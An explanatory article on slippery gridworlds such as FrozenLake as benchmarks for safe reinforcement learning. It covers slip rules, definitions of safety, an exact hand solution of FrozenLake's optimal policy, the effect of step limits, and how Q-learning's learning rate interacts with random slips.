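# Slippery gridworlds as a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning

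## What is a slippery gridworld, and what does safety mean in one?

A slippery gridworld is a small board of square cells on which a simulated agent moves one cell at a time, but sometimes in a different direction from the one it chose, such as up instead of left. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, use these boards as test environments because a laptop can run thousands of attempts in a few minutes. The boards are also small enough that researchers can often compute the best possible behaviour exactly and compare the agent's behaviour with it. Adding a few dangerous cells, such as holes, makes the board a test of safety, because the agent can slip into one without aiming for it.

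The standard example is FrozenLake, which comes with Gymnasium, an open-source library of practice environments. Its documentation page, Gymnasium's *Frozen Lake*, gives the small version of the map as four strings of letters: SFFF, FHFH, FFFH, HFFG. S is the start, F is frozen ice that the agent can walk on, H is a hole and G is the goal. Numbering the cells row by row from 0 gives this board:

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
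|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0 (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 1 | 4 | 5 (hole) | 6 | 7 (hole) |
| Row 2 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 (hole) |
| Row 3 | 12 (hole) | 13 | 14 | 15 (goal) |

### How a move works

The agent starts in cell 0 and has four actions: left, down, right and up. It observes only the number of the cell it is in, so it can't see the holes. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. Every other step earns 0, including a step into a hole. An episode, meaning one attempt from the start, ends when the agent reaches the goal or falls into a hole. If neither has happened after 100 steps, the environment cuts the episode off.

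The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in its chosen direction only with probability q, the success rate. Otherwise it slips in one of the two perpendicular directions, with equal probability. By default q is 1/3, so an agent that chooses left is equally likely to move left, up or down. Users can raise q, and at 3/4 each perpendicular move has a probability of 1/8.

As a formula, write m(s, a) for the cell that action a leads to from cell s when nothing goes wrong, and a₁ and a₂ for the two actions perpendicular to a. The probability of landing in cell s′ after choosing a in cell s is then

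P(s′ | s, a) = q · 1{s′ = m(s, a)} + ((1 − q)/2) · 1{s′ = m(s, a₁)} + ((1 − q)/2) · 1{s′ = m(s, a₂)}

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 if it doesn't. The edge of the board needs one more rule. A move off the edge leaves the agent where it is, so m(s, a) = s there.

An agent in cell 4, which has the edge on its left and a hole on its right, needs to get down to cell 8. If it chooses "down", it is equally likely to reach cell 8, slip left into the edge and stay in cell 4, or slip right into the hole. If it chooses "left", it is equally likely to stay in cell 4, slip up to cell 0, or slip down to cell 8. Both choices give it a 1/3 chance of reaching cell 8, but it can't fall into the hole if it chooses "left". The safe way down is therefore to keep choosing "left" until it slips into cell 8.

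No such trick works in cell 6, because it has a hole on either side. An agent that chooses "up" or "down" there can slip into either hole, so it falls with probability 2/3. The least dangerous choice is to move toward one of the holes, which lowers the probability to 1/3 because slips then carry the agent up or down.

### MDPs, policies and Q-values

FrozenLake is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The states are the 16 cells, and the formula above gives the transition probabilities. For example, an action taken in cell 4 has the same outcome probabilities however the agent got there.

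The 100-step limit complicates this slightly. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) note in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* that the best action in a task of fixed length generally depends on how many steps remain. A strict model would therefore include the current time step in the state.

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or its probabilities over actions, in each state. The agent chooses an action in only eleven cells of FrozenLake, since the holes and the goal end the episode. A policy that always takes the same action in a given cell is therefore a list of eleven actions, and there are 4¹¹ such lists, about four million.

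To compare actions within a cell, one needs a number for each. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted reward from taking it and then following a given policy:

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · (R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′)), summed over all cells s′

Here R is the reward for the step, and V(s′) is the expected discounted reward from s′ onwards under the policy, or 0 if the episode has ended. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. Q* is the Q-value under the best policy. Q-learning, used in many slippery-grid experiments, estimates Q* from the agent's own moves. A greedy policy takes the action with the highest learned Q-value in every state.

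With γ = 1 and no step limit, Q* on FrozenLake is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching the goal, and the map is small enough to solve by hand. In cell 14, just left of the goal, "right" oddly has a lower Q* (46/51, about 0.90) than "down", which points into the bottom edge (16/17, about 0.94). Both actions have a one-in-three chance of reaching the goal on that step, but "down" is better because a miss keeps the agent in the bottom row, whereas a miss from "right" can move it up to cell 10, one slip away from the trap at cell 6.

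### Other ways to slip

Textbooks used noisy moves well before FrozenLake. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has a 4×3 grid with one blocked cell and two exits, worth +1 and −1. Each move that doesn't reach an exit gives a reward of −0.04. Hahsler reproduces the rules in *MDP* and implements them in code. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and at right angles to it with probability 0.2, and it stays in place if it hits a wall. This is FrozenLake's slip rule with q = 0.8.

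Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction* describes a gridworld with a different disturbance, a crosswind that pushes the agent up by one or two cells in the middle columns. In the basic version of this windy gridworld, the wind in each column never changes, so the agent can learn to allow for it completely, and the grid has no hazards. The wind is random only in a variant set as an exercise, where it is one cell stronger a third of the time and one cell weaker another third.

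Later papers mostly adjust these ideas. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* keeps the perpendicular rule. In *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020), a slip instead moves the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and in the 2020 paper the agent doesn't know the probability of a slip. Dewanto and Gallagher's grid divides the slip probability equally among the three unchosen moves and staying put.

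If slips are perpendicular to the intended move, an agent beside a single hole can always move directly away from it at no risk, even when that means walking into a wall. This no longer works with random slips, because every action beside a hole then carries some chance of falling in.

The wording of a slip rule can also leave the true success rate unclear. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses an 8×8 grid where the agent has a 20% chance of slipping in "a random direction". If that direction can be the one the agent chose, the agent moves as intended 85% of the time rather than 80%. This ambiguity makes results from different papers hard to compare.

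Slips work differently in grids where the agent has a heading. In the labyrinth of *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023), the agent can turn left, turn right or move forward, and each action has a 10% chance of producing the result of one of the others. An agent facing a hazard may therefore step into it while trying to turn away, whereas a failed step forward only turns the agent on the spot.

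The location of the slippery tiles also matters. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022), in *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, built 24 grids in which only some tiles are slippery, each with an arrow showing which way it tends to carry the agent. In one family of these grids, the straight line to the goal runs over slippery tiles beside pits, and the safer path zigzags around them. The agent can therefore avoid slipping by taking a longer path, which it can never do in FrozenLake.

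*Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024) also confines the ice to the tiles around a patch of lava, but the agent can slip diagonally as well as sideways. It moves straight ahead with probability 3/9, to each side with probability 1/9 and to each forward diagonal with probability 2/9. An agent walking alongside a long edge of lava would therefore slip in with probability 1/9 + 2/9 = 3/9 at each step, the same as its probability of moving straight ahead.

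| Slip rule | Where the agent ends up | Example | Is there a risk-free move beside a single hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular | At right angles to the chosen move | *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021): 0.65 ahead, 0.175 to each side | Yes, directly away from it |
| Random neighbour | In any adjacent cell | *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*: slip probability 0.05 | No |
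| Tile-dependent | Where the tile's arrow points | Tappler and colleagues: probability set tile by tile | Depends on the arrow |
| Diagonal drift | To the side or diagonally forward | Pranger and colleagues: 3/9 ahead, 6/9 elsewhere | Yes, directly away from it |
| Wind | Further up than intended | Windy gridworld: 0, 1 or 2 cells, by column | Usually, if the wind is constant |

### Three meanings of safety

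A hazard cell is any cell the agent must not enter, such as a hole, a pit, a cliff or lava, and each entry counts as one violation. In FrozenLake, entering one ends the episode. In the slippery cliff-walking grid that EnvPool's *Toy Text* describes, stepping off the cliff subtracts 100 points and sends the agent back to the start without ending the episode, so one episode can contain several violations.

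In FrozenLake, reward is a poor measure of safety because falling into a hole and running out of time both give a reward of 0. An agent that always chooses "up" moves back and forth along the top row for 100 steps without falling into a hole or reaching the goal. If we ignore the step limit, the policy with the highest expected reward reaches the goal with probability 14/17, about 82%, and falls into a hole the other 18% of the time. EnvPool lists a reward threshold of 0.7 for this map, which an agent could meet while falling into a hole in 30% of episodes.

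The 4×3 world shows the same tension. For the cell to the left of the −1 exit, Hahsler computes a value of 0.70 for going up, which slips into the bad exit one time in ten, and 0.68 for pushing left against the blocked cell, which can't reach that exit in one step. The policy that maximizes expected reward goes up despite the risk, because each push left loses 0.04 in reward while the agent waits for a lucky slip.

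Safety needs its own measure, then, and researchers use the word for three different things.

**Committing few violations during training** is a demanding standard for an agent that learns by trial and error because, as Tappler and colleagues point out, it has to try unsafe behaviour to learn what is unsafe. In the slippery grid of *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints*, an unprotected agent failed in 36.48% of cases over 500 learning episodes.

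One way to measure safety is to count failures. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead sets a limit on accumulated cost and checks whether each successive policy stays within it. Once its algorithms found a policy within the limit, every later policy in training stayed within it too. This is a strong property, but it doesn't cover what happens before the first safe policy is found.

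Safety can mean that the finished policy has a low probability of violating the safety condition, regardless of what happened during training. Pranger and colleagues formally require that, starting from state s, the policy satisfy the safety condition for n steps with probability at least δ.

Whether any policy can meet a safety requirement depends on how high δ is and whether the agent must also reach a goal. The labyrinth task in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* requires the agent to reach the goal while avoiding unsafe states with a probability of at least 0.95. No policy could do this on default FrozenLake, where the highest achievable probability is 14/17 (about 0.82). If the agent only had to avoid the holes, always choosing "up" would succeed with probability 1.

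An agent can do badly on safety during training but well in evaluation, partly because it explores while learning. During training, it takes a random action with probability ε, the exploration rate, and some of these actions lead into pits. Tappler and colleagues started ε at 0.4 and multiplied it by 0.9999 after every episode, so it was still about 0.02 after 30,000 episodes. They set ε to 0 when evaluating a policy.

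Whether a policy is safe can also depend on where it starts. Pranger and colleagues trained one policy from a single fixed start on their lava grid and another from random starts, and required both to avoid the lava with probability 1. The policy trained from the fixed start failed this requirement in 51 of the 196 combinations of cell and heading, while the one trained from random starts met it wherever any policy could. Testing only from the usual starting cell could have missed most of those failures.

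**Safe behaviour when the grid changes.** A policy that is safe on the grid it was made for can fail on a slightly different one. For example, consider a FrozenLake policy that takes the shortest route to the goal from every cell, which from the start means going through cells 4, 8, 9, 13 and 14. It never falls when there is no slipping. With slipping at the default rate, it reaches the goal in about 4.5% of episodes and falls in nearly all the others.

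Moving a hole would be just as bad, because the agent observes only its cell number and could not detect that the map had changed.

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) deals with a milder form of this problem, in which the layout stays fixed and the slip probability is uncertain. Its grids offer two versions of every move. The normal version slips with a fixed probability, such as 0.25. The "best-effort" version lowers that probability by an uncertain amount between 0 and 0.1. A planner that considers only the worst case has no reason to prefer either version, because in that case both are equally likely to slip. But the best-effort version is never more likely to slip than the normal one, and it is less likely to slip whenever the reduction is above 0.

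## Why add slipping to a test of safety?

On a grid without slips, an agent that knows where the hazards are can avoid them by never choosing a move into one, even if its path runs right beside them. After training, a policy with one fixed action per cell follows the same path from the start every time, so one episode is enough to find out whether it enters a hazard.

With slips, the probability of a violation can be anything from 0 to 1. It depends on which cells the agent passes through, including any it slips into. On some boards, no policy can reach the goal without some risk of a violation.

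### Crossing a bridge

Imagine a bridge one cell wide and n cells long, with lava on both sides. Under the perpendicular slip rule, an agent that keeps heading across moves forward with probability q and slides off the side with probability 1 − q. To survive, it has to make n successful moves in a row:

P(survive) = qⁿ

At q = 0.9 and n = 5, the probability of surviving a crossing is 0.59, so an agent that moves as intended nine times out of ten still dies in about two crossings out of five.

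| Success rate q | Survives 5 cells | Survives 10 cells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 11% |
| 1/3 (FrozenLake's default) | 0.4% | 0.002% |

Suppose there is a way around the lava that always keeps one ordinary cell between the agent and the lava. A slip can move the agent into the cell beside the lava, but from there it can step directly away at no risk. This detour is completely safe however long it is, unlike the short route.

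A planner that ignores slips will miss the danger they create. In an exercise from MIT, an agent can reach its goal in 10 steps over a shaky bridge across lava, or in 12 steps by walking around. On the bridge, it has a 49% chance of falling at each step. A planner that assumes every move will have its most likely outcome takes the bridge, because staying on is slightly more likely than falling off. If all ten steps are on the bridge, about one crossing in 840 succeeds.

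Small risks also add up over long routes. One environment in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has two roads, and the agent follows the one it picks for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other is more rewarding but carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state at every step. If that risk were 1% per step, the agent would reach the end safely only 37% of the time.

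Whether a detour is worth taking depends on what the agent loses by taking it. In BridgeGrid, an exercise in Williams College's *Project 3*, the agent starts near a small reward, and a larger one lies across a narrow bridge between two chasms. With a slip probability of 0.2 and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent's best policy is not to cross. Without slips, the chasms wouldn't matter, and the agent would only need to weigh the longer walk against the larger reward.

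*Making Complex Decisions*, the chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook that introduces the 4×3 world, shows how the balance between risk and reward depends on the penalty for each step. From the third square of the bottom row, the agent can reach the +1 exit in three moves by passing right beside the −1 exit, or in seven by going around the blocked cell. At the usual penalty of 0.04 per step, the best policy takes the longer route. With a penalty between 0.085 and 0.43, it takes the shorter one. Below about 0.022, it takes no risks at all, even if that means walking into a wall repeatedly. Russell and Norvig point out that this balancing of risk and reward doesn't arise in deterministic search problems.

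The width of the bridge matters even more than its length. In *Bridge Crossing*, from MASA's suite of environments for safe reinforcement learning, a bridge three cells wide runs through four rows of lava. The slip probability is 0.04, divided equally among the four actions the agent didn't choose, one of which is to stay put. An agent that walks up the middle and steps back there after a sideways slip has about a 0.1% chance of falling in. On a bridge one cell wide, with the same slips, the chance would be about 8%. One spare cell on each side makes a fall roughly 80 times less likely, because the agent has to slip twice to fall.

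When an agent can slip, a limit on risk can act as a rule about distance. In the slippery cliff grid of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), some agents train with a shield, which blocks actions whose estimated chance of leading to a violation is too high. The shield keeps the agent a minimum distance from the lava, and that distance depends on whether the permitted risk is 0.01 or 0.001.

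### FrozenLake solved by hand

On FrozenLake, no detour is completely safe. We can find how much risk is unavoidable by computing the best policy exactly, with no discounting and no step limit.

The default success rate of 1/3 simplifies the choice of action. The three possible moves are equally likely, so choosing an action only rules out the neighbour in the opposite direction. Choosing "left", for example, rules out the cell on the right. In every cell, the best policy rules out the least valuable neighbour, which is the hole if there is a single hole next to the agent.

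Write V(s) for the probability of reaching the goal from cell s under this policy. A hole has value 0, and entering the goal counts as 1. Each V(s) is the average over the three places the agent can end up:

- V(0) = (2V(0) + V(4)) / 3
- V(4) = (V(0) + V(4) + V(8)) / 3
- V(8) = (V(4) + V(8) + V(9)) / 3
- V(1) = (V(0) + V(1) + V(2)) / 3
- V(2) = (V(1) + V(2) + V(3)) / 3
- V(3) = (V(2) + 2V(3)) / 3
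- V(9) = (V(8) + V(10) + V(13)) / 3
- V(13) = (V(9) + V(13) + V(14)) / 3
- V(14) = (V(13) + V(14) + 1) / 3
- V(6) = (V(2) + V(10) + 0) / 3
- V(10) = (V(6) + V(9) + V(14)) / 3

The first three equations reduce to V(0) = V(4) = V(8) = V(9), and the next three give the rest of the top row the same value. Call it x. The equations for cells 13 and 14 then give V(13) = (1 + 2x)/3 and V(14) = (2 + x)/3. Putting V(13) into the equation for cell 9 gives V(10) = (4x − 1)/3, and from that, V(6) = (7x − 1)/9. Only the equation for cell 10 remains. Multiplied by 3, it reads

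4x − 1 = x + (7x − 1)/9 + (2 + x)/3

which simplifies to 17x = 14. The probability of reaching the goal from the start is therefore 14/17, or 82.4%. The board below gives the best action and the value of each cell.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | left, 14/17 | up, 14/17 | up, 14/17 | up, 14/17 |
| Row 1 | left, 14/17 | hole | left or right, 9/17 | hole |
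| Row 2 | up, 14/17 | down, 14/17 | left, 13/17 | hole |
| Row 3 | hole | right, 15/17 | down, 16/17 | goal |

In every cell, this policy rules out a move to the neighbour with the lowest value, so no other action would do better. *FrozenLake-v1*, a worked example in code, gives the same values to three decimal places.

The policy looks strange if you assume the agent always moves where it aims. In six of the eleven cells, it aims at the edge of the board. In cells 8 and 10, it aims away from the goal because the moves toward the goal could end in a hole. It consistently aims for a cell nearer the goal only in cells 9 and 13.

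The agent risks falling only in cell 6, where even the best action leads into a hole with probability 1/3. Every other cell has at most one hole beside it, so the agent can choose an action that never leads there. The agent visits cell 6 an average of 9/17 times per episode and falls on a third of those visits, so its probability of falling in an episode is 3/17.

The agent can slip into cell 6 only from cell 10, and it could prevent that by choosing "down" in cell 10. But then it could slip into the hole at cell 11, which is worse, because from cell 6 it still has a 9/17 chance of reaching the goal. Staying out of cell 10 is no better, because in cell 9 the agent would have to risk slipping into the hole above.

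The shortest-path policy, which reaches the goal in only about 4.5% of episodes, fails in many more places. *Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, traces where its falls begin. About 31% of all episodes end with a fall from cell 4, which is on the planned route. Another 31% end with a fall from cell 1, which the agent reaches only by slipping off the route as it leaves the start cell. The policy's action in cell 1 is to go right, along the edge of a hole. A policy whose path looks reasonable on the map can be bad because of the actions it takes after a slip.

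### Safe forever, but never finished

An agent that always chooses "up" never leaves the top row, because that action cannot move it down. It therefore never falls, but it also never reaches the goal, even with no step limit.

This is the only way to be certain of avoiding the holes. Choosing "left" or "right" in the top row can make the agent slip down a row, and no cell below the top row is completely safe. By the same kind of calculation as before, an agent that has slipped to cell 4 and tries only to avoid the holes has a 27/28 chance of never falling, because it may get back to the top row but may also slip further down. The chance is 26/28 from cell 8 and 25/28 from cell 9. An agent trying to reach the goal therefore has to accept some risk as soon as it leaves the top row. On the same board without slips, it could reach the goal every time and never fall.

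Agents get stuck like this in practice. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents on a Frozen Lake board where moves succeed 95% of the time, with a penalty for falling into a hole. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, did not learn the task without a shield and stayed in the safe area near the start, but it learned to reach the goal when a shield was added. Counting only falls would not have revealed the unshielded agent's failure.

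### What the step limit costs

Cautious policies are slow, so the 100-step limit lowers their success rate. To find the best success rate within the limit, work backwards from the end. Let V_k(s) be the highest probability of reaching the goal from cell s with k steps left, and set V₀ to 0. Then

V_k(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V_{k−1}(s′), with the goal always counting as 1

With one step left, the agent can reach the goal only from cell 14, with probability 1/3. With two steps left, the probability from cell 14 rises to 1/3 + 1/9 = 4/9. In *FrozenLake*, ZhiqingXiao (2021) ran this recursion for all 100 steps and got about 0.74 for the start cell. The 100-step limit therefore lowers the chance of success by about eight percentage points.

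A step limit also makes some risks worth taking. Take an agent in cell 2 with five steps left. With no limit, it should choose "up", which keeps it out of cell 6, the most dangerous cell on the board. But it will have only four steps left after its next move, and the goal is three moves from cell 6 and five from cells 1 and 3. The agent therefore does better to choose "left" or "right", either of which may make it slip down into cell 6. A simpler case occurs in the 4×3 world, where an agent in the third square of the bottom row with only three steps left has to take the shortcut past the −1 exit.

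Discounting has a similar effect because it also penalizes delay. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best policy that Dive into Deep Learning computes differs from the one above only in cell 2, where it always chooses "left". It reaches the goal in 78% of episodes without a step limit and 73.0% with one. So the "optimal success rate" reported for this board could be 82%, 78%, 74% or 73%, depending on the discount factor and the step limit.

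ZhiqingXiao did the calculation because Gym, the library that Gymnasium grew out of, had mistakenly set FrozenLake's reward threshold at 0.78, which no agent could reach on average within 100 steps. On the larger 8×8 map, the threshold was 0.99, but the best possible average within the 200-step limit is about 0.91. The maintainers accepted ZhiqingXiao's change to attainable values.

### Are small grids good tests?

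That error would have been much harder to find in an environment too large to solve exactly. FrozenLake is easy to solve exactly. Dive into Deep Learning's program found the best policy for its discount factor after 14 passes over the board, or 896 one-step calculations.

When an agent can slip, a single fall no longer proves that it made a mistake, so knowing the optimum matters more. With no step limit, even the best policy falls in 18% of episodes. Researchers need to know that figure before they can call another policy unsafe, and they need many episodes to estimate how often that policy falls. *FrozenLake-v1* ran the same optimal policy for 100 episodes twice, and the policy succeeded 77% of the time in one run and 70% in the other. Dive into Deep Learning ran its own policy for 2,000 episodes and estimated a success rate of 73.6%, within one percentage point of the exact figure. Thousands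 of episodes take almost no compute on a board with 16 cells.

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) make the best-known argument for small grids as safety tests in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of environments that each illustrate one safety problem. They argue that simplicity makes learning easy and limits confounding factors (other possible explanations for a result). They also suggest treating such environments as minimal safety checks, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely even there is unlikely to behave safely in the real world, where testing is much more complicated.

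Moves in these grids don't slip, which makes some of the failures easy to interpret because bad luck with slips can't explain them. In one grid, the agent has to cross an island without touching the water, and it receives its distance from the water as extra information. Both algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested learned to reach the goal, but each stepped into the water more than 100 times along the way. They didn't use the distance because they had no mechanism for doing so.

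Failure isn't always this easy to interpret. An agent can fail because it explores badly or because someone chose poor settings, and Leike and colleagues had to tune their agents quite a bit before the agents collected even the ordinary reward well. An agent can also fail because it lacks information that a real system would have. FrozenLake's agent can't see the holes, whereas a robot with a camera might. Failure may also only confirm what everyone expected. *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments* (Leike, Krakovna and Orseau, 2017), a summary for general readers, describes the poor results as unsurprising because nobody had designed the agents to solve these problems.

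Even so, I think the argument holds for failure once researchers have ruled out these explanations.

If a method fails to avoid a few fixed hazards, even with plenty of practice and a safer policy available, it is unlikely to cope with hazards that are harder to recognize.

Success is much weaker evidence, because an agent has only eleven choices to make on FrozenLake and can get each one right without learning anything general about danger. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that testing can reveal a problem but can't prove there isn't one, and that simple grids can't reveal any problem caused by the complexity of real tasks.

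Failing a grid test tells us more about a method's safety than passing one. Suppose, for illustration, that 98% of the methods that would be safe in a real environment pass the test, and that 80% of the unsafe ones pass too. If we initially give a method a 50% chance of being safe, we should lower that to 9% if it fails, but raise it only to 55% if it passes.

Slips can make a pass more informative because they catch unsafe policies that would pass on a deterministic grid, such as FrozenLake's shortest-path policy. If adding slips cut the share of unsafe methods that pass from 80% to 40%, and safe methods still passed 98% of the time, a pass would raise the probability that a method is safe from 50% to 71%.

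## How does Q-learning learn when its moves are unreliable?

The best policy for FrozenLake came from solving equations that contain the slip probabilities. A learning agent doesn't know those probabilities or the map. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, works without them. The agent estimates how good each action is in each cell and updates one estimate after every move.

### One move at a time

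The estimates form a table with a row for each cell and a column for each action. On the small FrozenLake map that makes 16 × 4 = 64 numbers, which programmers usually set to zero at the start. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. With probability ε, pick an action at random. Otherwise pick the action with the highest number in the current cell's row.
2. Make the move, which may turn into a slip, and observe the reward and the new cell.
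3. Update the number for the action chosen in step 1.
4. Carry on from the new cell, or from the start if the episode is over.

The update in step 3 is

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)), with the maximum over all actions a′ in the new cell s′

The expression in the last pair of brackets is the target, which is what this particular move turned out to be worth. It adds the reward r to the discounted value of the best action in the new cell. If the agent has fallen into a hole or reached the goal, no more moves follow, so the target is just r. The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves toward the target. At α = 0.1, it moves a tenth of the way.

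Q-learning is an off-policy method because it calculates the target as if the agent will take the best action next, even when the agent is about to explore. When training ends, the agent switches to the greedy policy, so its behavior then depends only on which number in each row is the largest.

### Why it needs no model of the slips

Farama Foundation's *Frozenlake benchmark*, a tutorial for the environment, passes the cell, the action, the reward and the new cell to its update function. Gymnasium also returns the probability of the transition that just happened, but the tutorial's update doesn't use it.

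Q-learning's update doesn't need the probability of a slip because slips turn up in the agent's experience as often as they really occur. If an action beside a hole has three equally likely outcomes, worth 0.6, 0.3 and 0 for a fall, its true value is their average, 0.3. On FrozenLake without discounting, this is the probability that the agent will reach the goal.

If the estimate is already 0.3, the best outcome raises it by 0.3α and a fall lowers it by 0.3α, so the changes cancel out on average. Updates raise the estimate on average when it is below 0.3 and lower it when it is above. The estimate therefore drifts toward 0.3 from any starting point, although the agent never works out how often it slips.

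The agent also credits each result to the action it chose, whatever move the environment carried out. When it chooses "left" against the edge in cell 4 of FrozenLake and slips down to cell 8, it credits the result to "left", so it can learn to push against the edge with no concept of a wall or a slip.

Learning without a model takes longer than planning with one. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, using grids with obstacles but no hazards, where each step has a cost. On one grid with 99% reliable moves, value iteration, a planning method that uses the known probabilities, took about 0.4 seconds. Q-learning with purely random exploration ran for about 31 seconds without bringing the whole table to the correct values.

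### How far one fall moves the estimate

On a grid without slips, the best learning rate is 1, because the agent can learn where an action leads by trying it once. Georgiev and colleagues prove that with this rate the table becomes exactly right after finitely many updates, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every cell.

When moves can slip, a high learning rate makes the estimate depend too heavily on the last outcome. Suppose the estimate for the example action is at its true value of 0.3 when the agent falls. At α = 0.1, the new estimate is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.27. At α = 0.85, it is 0.15 × 0.3 + 0.85 × 0 = 0.045, so one unlucky fall makes the action look almost worthless.

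A fixed learning rate never stops causing such swings, because each new outcome always gets the same weight. Over many tries, the standard deviation of the estimate settles at

σ · √(α / (2 − α))

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes, about 0.245 here. At α = 0.1, the estimate is as noisy as a plain average of 19 tries, however long training lasts. At α = 0.85, it is as noisy as an average of fewer than two. A low rate reduces the noise but makes learning slower:

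| Learning rate | Estimate after a fall from 0.3 | Estimate after the best outcome from 0.3 | Long-run standard deviation | Tries needed to cover 90% of the distance from 0, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.045 | 0.555 | 0.21 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.056 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 0.297 | 0.303 | 0.017 | 230 |

These swings matter when they change which action looks best. Suppose the same cell also has a safe action that is always worth 0.35. The agent should prefer it, but at α = 0.85 a single lucky try raises the risky action's estimated value to at least 0.51. The risky action therefore looks better after one try in three. At α = 0.1, it looks better about 19% of the time, and at α = 0.01 about 0.2% of the time. If training stops while the risky action looks better, the finished policy always takes it in that cell.

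Q-learning corrects overestimates faster than underestimates. An agent that overrates a risky action keeps choosing it, and further falls soon bring the estimate down. But the agent mostly stops trying actions it underrates, so those errors can last until exploration happens to correct them. A few unlucky slips can therefore make an agent avoid its best route.

In cell 10 of FrozenLake, for example, the best action, "left", is worth 13/17 (0.76), and "down" is worth only 10/17 (0.59). If the values of all the neighbouring cells are already correct and the agent keeps trying both actions, "down" will still look better than "left" about 4% of the time at a learning rate (α) of 0.1, and at least 22% of the time at 0.85.

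Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015), in *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, explain that such errors do the most damage when the gap in value between two actions is about the same size as the noise. If the gap is much larger than the noise, the agent rarely confuses the actions, and if the gap is tiny, confusing them does little harm.

Georgiev and colleagues found that high learning rates quickly become a problem. On one of their grids, the shortest path has 28 steps. With 99% reliable moves and no random exploration, an agent trained at α = 0.5 took at most 34 steps, whereas at α = 0.99 its longest path was 2,205 steps. Less reliable moves required lower rates. On two smaller grids with 90% reliable moves, the whole table converged with α = 0.1 and random exploration. At 70%, it converged only with a rate that shrank as the agent repeated an action. At 50%, the shrinking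 rate still worked on one grid, but no version of it worked on the other.

Q-learning can produce a good policy even when the values in its table are wrong. With α and ε both at 0.5 on the 28-step grid, the estimate for the starting cell reached the correct value in only 32% of runs, yet the agent's paths were all between 28 and 31 steps long.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the table converges to Q* with probability 1 under certain conditions. The grid must be a finite MDP with bounded rewards, and for discounted problems γ must be below 1. The agent must also try every action in every cell infinitely often. Finally, the learning rates α₁, α₂, α₃, … that it uses on successive tries of the same action in the same cell must satisfy

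Σ αₙ = ∞ and Σ αₙ² < ∞

The learning rates must sum to infinity so that the estimate can move any distance from a bad starting value. Their squares must have a finite sum so that the rates shrink fast enough for the noise to die out. A rate of 1/n on the nth try meets both conditions, as does 1/n^ω with 1/2 < ω ≤ 1. A fixed rate of 0.1 fails the second condition.

The theorem does not bound the error after any finite number of moves, or guarantee a minimum quality for the greedy policy at that point. Real training runs also routinely break its conditions by using fixed learning rates and a finite number of tries.

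Meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee good results in a finite run either. With a learning rate of 1/n, the estimate is the plain average of all the targets. The early targets are wrong because they rely on the values of neighbouring cells that the agent hasn't learned yet, but they count as much as the latest ones. In FrozenLake nearly all the early targets are 0, so they keep the average too low for a long time.

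*Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LD2Z learning rate and its generalization* (2026) compares three ways of setting the rate over a run of n updates:

| Learning rate at update t | How fast the influence of the starting table fades | What happens to the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Exponentially in t | Never dies out |
| Proportional to 1/t^ω, with ω between 1/2 and 1 | Only exponentially in t^(1−ω) | Shrinks like 1/t^(ω/2) |
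| Falling in a straight line to 0 at update n | Exponentially in t | Down to the order of 1/n^(1/4) by the end |

In its main comparison, all three schedules start at 0.05, and the middle one has ω = 0.65. Over 5,000 updates, the middle schedule's learning rates add up to about 2.7, compared with 125 for the linear schedule. The theorem's first condition concerns an infinite sum, so a schedule can satisfy it and still barely change the Q-table in a run of realistic length.

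Over 1,000 runs on a 4×4 grid where moves worked 90% of the time, the straight-line schedule ended closer to Q* on average than the fixed rate did. But the grid had no holes, and its discount factor was 0.1, so a reward two steps away counted a hundredth as much as an immediate one. FrozenLake's goal is at least six moves from the start, which makes learning much slower. The straight-line schedule also requires the programmer to decide in advance how long training will last.

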